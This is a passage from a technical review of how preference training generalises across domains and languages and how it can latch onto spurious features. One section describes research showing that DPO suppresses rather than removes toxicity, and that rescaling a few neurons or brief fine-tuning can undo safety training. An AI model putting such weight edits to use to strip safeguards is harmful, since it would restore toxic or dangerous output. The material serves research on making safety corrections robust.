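Here $A$ is accuracy and $\beta$ is a line, fitted to ordinary models, that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. A positive value means the model does better on the target than ordinary models with the same source accuracy. The measure accounts for differences in source accuracy, but it needs enough ordinary models to fit the line, and it doesn't replace the target score.

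Win rates are also hard to compare across domains because the model is judged against a different kind of summary in each. On Reddit posts it has to beat an informal summary, and on news it has to beat the highlights published with the article. A lower win rate on news could mean that the model summarises news badly or that the highlights are harder to beat. Training on news and testing on Reddit posts would help to separate the two, since the gap should turn negative in that direction if the highlights are harder to beat. Karouzos and colleagues ran each transfer in one direction only, which they list among their limitations.

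### Offline against online training

KTO and ORPO on Llama-3.1-8B do fit the claim that offline methods are brittle. Each had two versions that used only Reddit data, one with an SFT stage and one without. On news, KTO scored 41 and 51 per cent and ORPO scored 35 and 48, well below the 59 or 60 that the online methods reached.

The DPO results fit the claim only when the model had no SFT first. A base model trained directly with DPO scored 85.17 on Reddit posts and 38.29 on news. With SFT on Reddit posts before DPO, the news score was 20 points higher. A model that has never seen an example summary may have to learn the task and the preference from the same pairs, which seems to tie what it learns more closely to Reddit.

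On OLMo-3-7B, online training had no clear advantage. With training only on Reddit data, the online methods PPO and GRPO scored 41.70 and 42.80 on news. DPO also scored 41.70, and one of the two versions of ORPO, an offline method, reached 54.00.

The highest news scores without machine-written training data also came from an offline method. For both models, this was SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, followed by DPO on Reddit pairs alone. It scored 68.50 on Llama and 66.90 on OLMo, against 63.09 and 55.87 for the best online versions. The method needs human-written news summaries but no preference pairs about news. Its results are good evidence for another of the study's conclusions, that the choice of data for adapting to the new domain matters more than the choice of objective. Even SFT alone on the mixture brought Llama to 57.31 on news, almost level with source-only DPO.

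Adding a second round of SFT before DPO also helped. Llama scored 56.82 on news when it went straight from SFT on news to DPO on Reddit pairs, and 65.56 when it had a round of SFT on Reddit summaries in between. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the extra round brings the model back to the kind of text in the preference pairs.

These results don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the methods ran with different settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was ten times higher for DPO and ORPO than for PPO and GRPO, and slightly lower still for KTO. Different objectives need different learning rates, so a single value wouldn't have been fairer. But some of the difference between DPO's large changes and GRPO's modest ones on Reddit posts may come from the settings. The models are also small, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that larger ones may generalise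 differently.

An earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), found that how far training carries over to new inputs depends on the test. It compared SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which PPO trains the model against a separate reward model. The study used LLaMA 7B, an older model, and the same transfer from Reddit posts to news. RLHF beat SFT in both domains, but the two methods had similar gaps between domains. The reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs fell only slightly, from 75.8 per cent on Reddit to 71.6 per cent on news.

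Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow instructions. On a varied collection of new instructions, SFT and RLHF had similar gaps. RLHF held up much better on instructions with several steps that build on each other, which were further from the training data. They therefore suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the distance from the training data. They didn't test DPO, so their results don't show how offline preference training compares. Their PPO model improved on SFT for Reddit posts, whereas PPO lost 15 points there in the newer study. PPO's results evidently depend a good deal on how it is run.

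Online methods also learn from more responses per prompt than SFT usually does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. GRPO, which generated eight solutions per problem, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did less well. When SFT received as many solutions as GRPO, about 138,000 in total, it generalised as well as GRPO, even though about 98,000 of those solutions had wrong final answers. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports a similar result for decision-making tasks, where SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning once the training prompts were varied enough.

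Both studies use tasks where a program can check the answer, and neither uses preference pairs. Even so, they are a reason to be cautious about crediting online training itself with better transfer. The improvement might come from the more varied responses to which online training exposes the model.

### Machine-made pairs from the target domain

A developer often has plenty of prompts from a new domain but no preference labels for it. Karouzos and colleagues used pseudo-labelling in this situation. A larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three responses to each target prompt. The researchers paired each response with the human one already in the dataset, and labelled the teacher's as chosen and the human's as rejected without comparing the two. They then trained the smaller model with SFT on the teacher's responses and, except in the SFT-only version, with preference training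 on the pairs.

This produced the highest news scores in the study, in per cent.

| Training on machine-made news data | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 83.37 | 70.54 |
| SFT, then DPO | 78.50 | 72.26 |
| SFT, then KTO | 83.01 | 70.16 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 82.38 | 71.45 |
| SFT, then PPO | 61.42 | 60.92 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 80.19 | 68.89 |

Nearly all the benefit came from imitating the teacher, and the contrast between the two responses added very little. SFT, which does not use the rejected response, did best on Llama and came within two points of the best method on OLMo.

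One possible reason the teacher's data helped so much is quantity, since the news collection has 287,000 articles and the Reddit one 92,000 pairs. To check this, Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on a tenth of the machine-made data. The news score hardly changed, going from 83.37 to 83.68 for SFT and from 78.50 to 77.08 for DPO. They conclude that the relevance of the domain matters most.

That test rules out the quantity of data as the explanation, but the teacher's data also differ from the Reddit data in being about news and written by a strong language model. The SFT results allow comparisons that change one of these at a time.

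| SFT data | Source (Reddit) | Target (news) |
|---|---|---|
| Human summaries of Reddit posts | 59.57 | 36.07 |
| Human summaries of news | 66.20 | 54.90 |
| Teacher's summaries of news | 95.70 | 83.37 |

Training Llama on human-written news summaries instead of human-written Reddit summaries raised its news score by 19 points. Replacing the human-written news summaries with the teacher's raised it by another 28, so the teacher's writing mattered at least as much as the domain. The Reddit results support this, since Llama scored 95.70 per cent on Reddit posts after training on the teacher's news summaries and no Reddit posts.

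It is less clear that the teacher's writing is better in a way readers would notice. When Karouzos and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano 200 of the machine-made pairs, it preferred the teacher's response to the human one in 96.5 per cent of news pairs and 97.5 per cent of cooking pairs. They take this as confirmation that the pairs are sound. But GPT-5-nano also judges the final test, which compares the trained model's summaries with human ones again. Training pushes the model to write like the teacher and not like the human, so if it imitates well, a judge that almost always prefers the teacher is nearly certain to give it a high win rate, whether or not people would agree.

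The imitation also made the summaries more alike. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles, turned each summary into a vector representing its meaning, and measured semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity between the vectors. A score of zero would mean that all 16 summaries had the same meaning. The table gives the scores for Llama on news.

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
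|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Machine-made news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

After SFT or offline training on the teacher's data, the model gives nearly the same summary each time it summarizes the same article. It also repeats itself across articles, starting its summaries of a piece on food trends, a travel article about a Greek island and a column on video technology in football with "The article discusses". The model trained on Reddit pairs had started its travel summary with the island and its football summary with Frank Lampard's disallowed goal.

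Karouzos and colleagues credit online training with preserving diversity. The lower row supports this, but in the upper row PPO has the least diverse output of all and KTO, an offline method, has the most diverse after SFT. Kirk and colleagues also found much lower diversity after PPO than after SFT. Some sameness may be harmless or even welcome in news summaries, since a reader usually needs only one account of an article. The 16 summaries also contradicted each other less often after training on the teacher's data. Sameness would matter more in fiction or brainstorming, and the win rate doesn't measure it because the judge sees one response at a time.

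### What the judge noticed about cooking

Moving from engineering to cooking questions seemed to cause almost no loss in performance. After source-only DPO, Llama's answers won 60.73 per cent of comparisons on engineering questions and 61.45 per cent on cooking questions. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the qualities the judge rewards in advice, such as clarity and directness, transfer more easily than the conventions of news summaries.

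However, the base model had already scored 61.37 on cooking. DPO training on engineering answers raised Llama's score by 6 points on engineering but by less than a tenth of a point on cooking, so the gap was near zero even though the improvement hardly transferred. The base model may have scored high mainly because its answers were compared with forum comments of uneven quality. For example, one user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, and whether string beans would work instead. The human answer in the dataset recommends putting potatoes there and addresses neither question.

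The DPO model's answer to the same user reads as if an engineer wrote it. It explains that juices run off a bare pan onto the bottom of the oven, where they smoke and can start a fire. Models also trained on cooking answers talked about stock, gravy and mirepoix, the French mixture of carrots, onions and celery. The judge often rated both kinds of answer as helpful. It was told only to choose the response that was more helpful to the user, so it had no reason to penalise an engineer's approach to cooking.

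The researchers therefore wrote a second set of instructions that had the judge act as a culinary critic. It now scored responses on whether they sounded like a cooking professional and used ordinary kitchen terms, as well as on accuracy and usefulness. Scores fell under this domain-aware judge, which shows that the first judge's scores had left something out. But models trained on AskCulinary answers also lost about 3 points, so part of the fall reflects a stricter standard for all models. Only a loss beyond that can count as evidence that engineering habits carried over.

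To check the judge against human judgement, volunteers compared 60 pairs of responses from each forum, with three people assigned to each set. On cooking questions, the judge agreed with individual volunteers 62 to 80 per cent of the time, and the volunteers agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. This suggests the judge is about as reliable as one volunteer. But the volunteers didn't need to know about cooking, and they answered the same general question about helpfulness, so they could have overlooked the same things as the judge. It is also debatable whether sounding like a chef is part of giving good advice, since a cook who wants to avoid a smoky kitchen might prefer the engineer's answer.

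When a developer corrects a specific fault and tests the correction in a new domain, a judge told to pick the more helpful answer may overlook the fault entirely. The judge's instructions therefore have to describe what the correction was meant to change.

### From cybercrime to violence

The safety experiment used requests and preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with about 12,300 pairs on cybercrime and 6,800 examples on violence and physical harm. The teacher was instructed to decline harmful requests without judging the user and to suggest a safe alternative. Training on machine-made data again gave the highest scores, with near-perfect refusal rates across the categories of harm.

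DPO on human-labelled pairs could make a safe model less safe. In one case, DPO lowered the score of a model that had already had safety training from 99.78 to 74.52 per cent on cybercrime requests and from 95.64 to 63.14 per cent on violence requests. Its failures rose from about 1 in 450 to 1 in 4 on cybercrime, and from about 1 in 23 to more than 1 in 3 on violence. The score fell further on violence, the new domain, but domain shift can't explain the damage, because the model also got much worse on cybercrime, the kind of request it was training on.

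Likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues found in their refusal experiment, could cause a drop like this, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it did.

Among the methods that used no machine-made data, Karouzos and colleagues recommend KTO as the best balance of safety and robustness. Its advantage over DPO may come from its loss function. In the form they give, KTO's loss always gets worse when a good response becomes less likely, a protection that DPO lacks. But KTO's learning rate was also less than a tenth of DPO's. If the SFT stage had already made a model safe, smaller steps would have preserved more of that safety whatever the loss function. Training each method at the other's learning rate would show which explanation is right.

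All the test requests come from categories of harm, so the safety scores can't show whether the model overgeneralises, for example by refusing a novelist who asks how a stabbing would look to a witness.

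## New languages: toxicity training in English only

The forum questions and harmful requests in the last section were all in English. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models with DPO only on English pairs and measured how much toxic text the models generated in 17 languages. Toxicity fell sharply, which was unexpected because earlier studies had found that safety training in English did little to protect models against malicious requests in other languages, even Chinese.

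### English pairs, 17 languages

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had built the 24,576 training pairs automatically. They gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, sentences from Wikipedia and had it continue each one twice. The chosen continuation was the model's ordinary output. For the rejected one, they used a toxicity classifier attached to the model to push its internal state towards toxic wording during generation.

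Li and colleagues trained six base models on these pairs and tested them on about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Some prompts were professionally translated from English, and others were written to elicit toxicity specific to one culture. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective API, an automated scorer, rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. A prompt counted against the model if at least one of its 25 continuations scored above 0.5. To measure fluency, the researchers used a separate multilingual model to compute perplexity, which is higher when a continuation is harder to predict from the prompt. The table gives averages over the 17 languages.

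| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation, before DPO | After DPO | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.56 | 25.38 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.31 | 17.01 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

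The larger models improved less, but size may not be the reason. To save memory, Li and colleagues trained less than 2 per cent of the parameters in the models with 7 billion or more. The smaller BLOOM model also stayed more toxic when they trained it this way than when they trained all of its parameters.

In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. This ranking uses the toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, which fell from 0.502 to 0.157 on average.

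Perplexity rose in every model, but this doesn't necessarily mean the writing got worse. About 40 per cent of the prompts contain toxic words, and after an abusive opening a civil continuation is harder to predict than more abuse. For example, one prompt is a threat to kill gay people. Before training, mGPT continued the Spanish version with an insult. After training, it closed the quotation and continued with a news report about the deaths of some young people, which is grim but not abusive in its wording. There was little sign of wider damage. The larger BLOOM model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese changed by less than a point.

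### How the same neurons serve several languages

Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case where the network's hidden representations are held fixed, an implicit reward does no better than chance on tokens absent from the training responses. Transfer to Korean seems to conflict with this result, but DPO on a whole network also changes the hidden representations, and Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to those changes.

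The models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, a list of numbers known as the residual stream passes up through the stack, and every layer adds something to it. One part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds a sum over thousands of neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j g(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as it reaches the MLP. Each neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_j$, which determines what it adds to the stream. The neuron's activation is $g(k_j \cdot x)$, where $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and makes most negative ones nearly zero. When the activation is large, the neuron adds a lot of its value vector and makes certain next words more likely.

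To find the neurons that contribute to toxic text in mGPT, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell toxic English comments from harmless ones by the model's internal state. The classifier gave them a direction in the residual stream that represents toxicity. Of the model's 196,608 value vectors, they took the 100 closest to that direction and kept the 36 whose neurons were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

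These neurons' value vectors promote words of similar meaning in several languages at once. One promotes "women" along with the French "femmes", the Dutch "vrouwen" and the Swedish "kvinnor". The neurons' key vectors respond to toxic prompts in many languages. The label "toxic" is loose, though, because "women" is not a toxic word and the researchers could not name a theme for more than a third of the 36 neurons.

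They then changed the activations directly. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising those of four neurons with sexual themes made the model complete "I want to" obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO on the English pairs, the average activation of the 36 neurons had fallen in every language.

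On this account, transfer depends on how similarly the model represents two languages. Training changes the network so that toxic English prompts no longer produce a large $k_j \cdot x$. This change carries over to a Spanish prompt if its residual stream resembles that of the English prompt with the same meaning. Li and colleagues measured this resemblance by taking 200 toxic prompts with their translations and checking how often the model's representation of a translation picked out the English original. This retrieval accuracy correlated with the fall in toxicity at 0.73 in mGPT and at between 0.59 and 0.78 in three other models.

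A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half the variation between languages, and it doesn't explain why some languages resemble English more than others. The four languages that gained least had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, while the Romance and Germanic languages are closely related to English and share its alphabet. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Czech also uses the Latin alphabet and still did badly. But 17 languages are too few to separate the effect of being related to English from the effect of the amount of training text.

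### Bypassing toxicity and removing it

A correction can remove a behaviour by changing the components that produce it so that they no longer can. It can also bypass the behaviour by leaving those components intact but preventing ordinary inputs from activating them. Both look the same in a test of the model's responses, but a bypassed behaviour can come back.

Lee and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium learned to bypass its toxic value vectors when they trained it with DPO on the pairs they had made. The training lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left its parameters practically unchanged. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. But small changes spread over many layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which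 moved it away from the regions where the toxic neurons respond.

Suppose a hostile prompt gave a toxic neuron a $k_j \cdot x$ of 2 before training and gives it 0.2 afterward. The neuron can still produce the same output, but it is now barely active. Multiplying its key vector by ten would bring the product back to 2. Lee and colleagues did this to seven of the model's 98,304 neurons, and toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its level before training. Perplexity stayed the same, so the model wrote as fluently as it had before the change.

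Doing this requires access to the model's parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that users could undo the correction through prompts alone. The risk is relevant to models whose parameters are public. Lee and colleagues also cite studies that undid safety training with further fine-tuning, in some cases on as few as 100 examples. The danger is probably greater for a correction that has carried over to other languages, because the shared neurons that let English training help Spanish could also let one small edit bring toxicity back in both. This is an inference, since Lee and colleagues worked only in English, but it is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, who used four neurons to produce obscene completions in four languages.

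Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, accept that the toxic capability survives DPO but dispute that the toxic neurons explain much of DPO's effect. They took a model that had not undergone DPO, set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO values, and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by suppressing these neurons, this should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO does, but it achieved 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

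The rest of the effect comes from tiny changes in the activations of neurons throughout the network. A little over half of these changes reduce toxicity and the others increase it, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sort the helpful ones into four groups, according to whether the neuron's value vector points towards toxicity or away from it, and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. (A negative activation is always small, but it makes the neuron add the reverse of its value vector.)

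| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | Adds less toxicity |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls | Subtracts more toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | Pushes harder against toxicity |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | Pushes less towards toxicity |

Lee and colleagues had considered only the first row of the table. When Yang and colleagues copied the post-DPO activations of all four groups into the untrained models, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two. That test is slightly biased toward a good result because it leaves out every neuron that DPO pushed the wrong way. In a better test, they imitated DPO without using the trained model. They shifted 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in the direction given by the table.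 This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Multiplying seven key vectors by ten overpowers DPO's thousands of small changes without reversing them, so a few neurons can bring toxicity back even if quietening them was a minor part of how training reduced it. Similarly, lowering the 36 neurons in mGPT by hand showed that they can control toxicity in 17 languages, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how much of DPO's effect passes through them. In GPT-2 Medium the comparable figure was only a quarter. Yang and colleagues tested only English, so it is unclear whether the more diffuse changes are also shared between languages. The link between retrieval accuracy and transfer holds under either account because it doesn't depend on which neurons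 reduce toxicity.

The accounts differ more over what could undo the correction. Lee and colleagues see the weak point as a small set of intact components that someone could switch back on. Yang and colleagues suspect from their findings that small disruptions anywhere in the network could undo the correction because it is spread so thinly, but they did not test this. If they are right, repairing or deleting the toxic neurons would not make the correction secure.

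### Languages with little training text

Li and colleagues could not test the languages where their explanation predicts the weakest transfer, because Perspective API covers only languages with a lot of digital text. Later work has narrowed their 2024 finding more than contradicted it. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety transfers unreliably between languages, and that methods effective in English often do worse in languages with few resources or complex word forms.

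Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at four such languages: Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They did no preference training of their own. Instead they examined existing models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to see whether a harmful request in these languages moves the model's internal state in the direction that a harmful request in English does. The English direction $r_{\mathrm{en}}$ is the average state for harmful English prompts minus the average for safe ones. They computed the same difference, $r_\ell$, for each language $\ell$, and then the share of the English signal that it retains:

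$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\mathrm{en}} \cdot r_{\mathrm{en}}} \times 100$$

A score of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language shift the state as far along the English direction as English ones do. Zero means no shift in that direction, and a negative score means a shift the opposite way. The table gives the scores for prompts translated literally from English.

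| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve scores are below 10 per cent, and half are negative. Native speakers also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture and idiom, but this changed the scores by at most about 3 points, so most of the loss seems to come from the change of language.

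This is evidence about the models' internal states, since the analysis doesn't count how often they complied with the requests. It also lacks a comparison with a well-covered language. A score of 5 per cent for Twi would be alarming if French scored 90, but much less so if French scored 15. Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the harmful content but fail to connect it to refusal. Their evidence is that literal and localised prompts have very similar representations, but this shows only that the models treat two versions of a Twi request alike, which they might also do if they understood neither.

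The behaviour differs too. Li and colleagues trained models to avoid abusive wording when continuing a text, whereas refusing a politely worded request for help with a crime requires the model to recognise what the user wants. Oppong and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which English preference training made models refuse harmful requests more often in other languages, but they note that these studies used literal translations and mostly better-resourced languages. There is therefore good evidence that English-only training reduces toxic wording in major languages, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Without testing, a developer has little reason to assume that any safety correction has carried over to languages such as Twi or Hausa.

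Researchers have since tried to produce transfer deliberately. One approach builds on the idea that languages share parts of the network. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) targets neurons that support safe behaviour in several languages, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) extends this to whole pathways through the network. On two multilingual tests, and with both models tested, the pathway method let through fewer harmful requests on average than SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO. The gains were larger outside the best-resourced languages, where the success rate of harmful requests fell from 49.52 to 10.79 per cent in one case and from 37.78 to 5.71 per cent in another.

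The other approach is to include the new language in training. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses a language model to translate 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study of Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, for which preference pairs are hard to collect. In that study, SFT followed by KTO, which needs no pairs, cut toxicity by 99 per cent. The review also warns about copying refusals from a teacher model. In one study this made models harder to attack in many languages, but without filtering it raised attack success rates by up to 16.6 points because the student learned from the teacher's ambiguous refusals.

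## Broken correlations: learning the wrong difference between two answers

A correction can also fail on a familiar subject and in a familiar language if the model has learned the wrong difference between the two answers. Suppose the safe answers in a set of preference pairs hedge more than the unsafe ones. The model may learn to prefer safety, hedging or a mixture of the two. If hedging and safety are no longer correlated on new inputs, a model that learned to prefer hedging will underrate safe answers that are direct. If harmful answers hedge more than safe ones, it may even prefer the harmful ones.

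*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example and argues that preference training produces such mistakes systematically. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a forum post by three of the paper's four authors, states the claim more boldly, saying that DPO and RLHF make a model care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with correct labels and unlimited data. The theorem behind this claim is slightly weaker.

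### How a spurious feature gains weight

Moya and colleagues treat each response as a list of features. Features that determine how good the response is, such as accuracy, are causal, and the rest, such as length, are spurious. They assume that the model's utility is linear, meaning that it scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. They also assume that training changes only the weights, and by little enough to keep the margins well below 1. The correlations between spurious and causal features must be imperfect, because no amount of data could separate two features that matched exactly.

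For one preference pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the list of feature differences, chosen minus rejected. The margin is then $\beta\,\tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the start of DPO. On the first step every pair counts equally, so the weights move in proportion to $\mu$, the average of $\Delta\phi$. If the chosen responses are longer on average, length gains weight at once, even if the annotators never cared about it. The pushes weaken as the margins grow, and for small margins they balance when

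$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$, a matrix that records how large the feature differences are and which ones go together. The number of training pairs does not appear in the equation, so more pairs give better estimates of $\Sigma$ and $\mu$ but don't change the solution that training approaches. Moya and colleagues prove that this solution "generically" gives weight to spurious features if those features differ on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if their differences correlate with those of the causal features. The exception is when these two effects cancel exactly.

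A small example shows why this happens and when it doesn't. Quality is the causal feature and length is the spurious one. The chosen response is always better, by 1 unit in half the pairs and by 3 units in the other half, so every label is correct. It is also 1 unit longer on average in both columns of the table, with random variation in length (variance 1). The weights are in units of $2/\beta$.

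| | Extra length grows with the quality gap | Extra length is the same at any quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra length when the quality gap is 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average extra length when the quality gap is 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weight on quality | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Weight on length | 0 | 0.17 |

In the right-hand column, quality alone gives only a small margin on the close pairs. The chosen response is longer by the same amount in these pairs as in the others, so putting some weight on length lowers the loss. In the left-hand column, length is a noisy copy of quality and adds nothing, so its final weight is zero.

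Training therefore does not give lasting weight to every correlated feature. Exact cancellation is a mathematical coincidence, but it happens whenever the labels depend only on the causal features and the average spurious difference is proportional to the causal one. Real data will rarely be exactly proportional, but the spurious weight will be small when they are close. A short training run may still leave the model relying on length, because on the first step length gains weight half as fast as quality in both columns. In one of the paper's linear experiments, which met the conditions for cancellation, the spurious weights rose above the formula's prediction early on and then drifted back down, but they were still above it when training stopped.

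RLHF trains its separate reward model with the same loss, except that $\beta$ is 1 and there is no reference model, so the argument applies to it too.

### More pairs and the same mistake

In this theory, a model's error after a correlation breaks has two parts. One comes from the finite sample of pairs and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from the spurious weights, and more pairs from the same source do not reduce it.

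Moya and colleagues tested this on a small neural network. They scrambled the causal and spurious features together before the network saw them, so it had no separate weights for the two kinds. When they reversed the correlation at test time, pair accuracy stayed near 25 per cent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. That is well below chance, so the network was usually following the spurious features when they favoured the wrong answer.

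In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose the better of two hotels from short descriptions. One prompt pairs a $98, 2.5-star hotel 4.6 miles from the convention centre with a $300, 4-star hotel 1.9 miles away. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determine a hotel's true value in this dataset, and the labels depend only on that value. The descriptions also give seven spurious attributes: street number, floor, building age, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees. In training, the better hotels had newer buildings, larger lobbies and more staff, and the correlation between the spurious attributes and true value was 0.99.

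After DPO on 5,000 pairs, the model chose correctly in 92 per cent of new pairs with the same correlation. Its accuracy fell to 74 per cent when the researchers removed the correlation and to 64 per cent when they reversed it. A developer who tested only on held-out pairs would have missed this drop. But 64 per cent is above chance, so the causal features outweighed the spurious ones in most decisions, unlike in the neural network.

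### Training on ties

The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features. For example, "No, it's Canberra" and a wordier version of the same correction could form a tie. The labels must be balanced, so the developer either picks the chosen response at random or includes the pair twice, with the labels swapped. The loss function stays the same.

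The two labels don't cancel out, because DPO pushes harder when the model's preference disagrees with the label. Suppose the model prefers the wordier answer by a margin of 2. A label that agrees pushes the margin up with a strength of $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, while the opposite label pushes it down with a strength of $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. Together they give a net push of 0.762 towards zero. With a single random label, the expected push is half as large. The table gives the strengths at other margins.

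| Margin on the tie | Push up from the agreeing label | Push down from the opposing label | Net push towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.964 |

The two answers are equally good, so in the linear model only the spurious features can produce a margin between them, and training on the tie changes only those features' weights. Once the margin reaches zero, the tie has no further effect. The model still needs ordinary pairs to learn that quality matters.

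Moya and colleagues also derive how much the ties help. If the spurious differences have the same variance in every direction, training with ties multiplies the size of the spurious weights by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, $\lambda_0$ is the variance of the spurious differences in those pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is their variance in the ties. With 30 per cent ties and five times the variance, the factor is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about a third. The proof needs one more assumption, that adding ties doesn't strengthen the pull of the ordinary pairs on the spurious weights. In linear models, the measured reductions matched the formula. The causal weights also moved closer to the values they would have had with no spurious features in the data.

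A training set with 25 per cent ties raised the neural network's accuracy under reversal from about 25 to about 70 per cent. The ties helped little when the training set was small, because most of the error then came from the lack of data.

The hotel experiment compared two kinds of tie, each a pair of hotels of nearly equal value. In an informative tie, one hotel, picked at random, got the best spurious attributes and the other got the worst. In an uninformative tie, the attributes still followed true value, so the two hotels had similar lobbies and staffing. Ties made up 30 per cent of the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

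| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With uninformative ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties, about a tenth of them informative | 91 | 84 | 82 |
| With informative ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

Informative ties recovered most of the accuracy lost under reversal without reducing accuracy on familiar pairs. In a separate series of runs, making only 10 per cent of the data ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11 points, compared with 22 points when half the data were ties.

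Informative ties led to a better score with the correlation reversed than with it removed. This is probably because hotels of similar value in the reversed test also have similar spurious attributes, so these attributes have little influence on close decisions. When the attributes are random, one of two hotels of nearly equal value can have a much larger lobby, and a model that still puts a little weight on lobby size would make more mistakes.

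In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied which ties to use. They ranked possible ties by the size of the margin an already trained model gave them, since a tie with no margin has no effect. Using the 500 ties with the largest margins gave 92.1 per cent accuracy on reversed hotel pairs, compared with 74.6 per cent for 500 ties picked at random.

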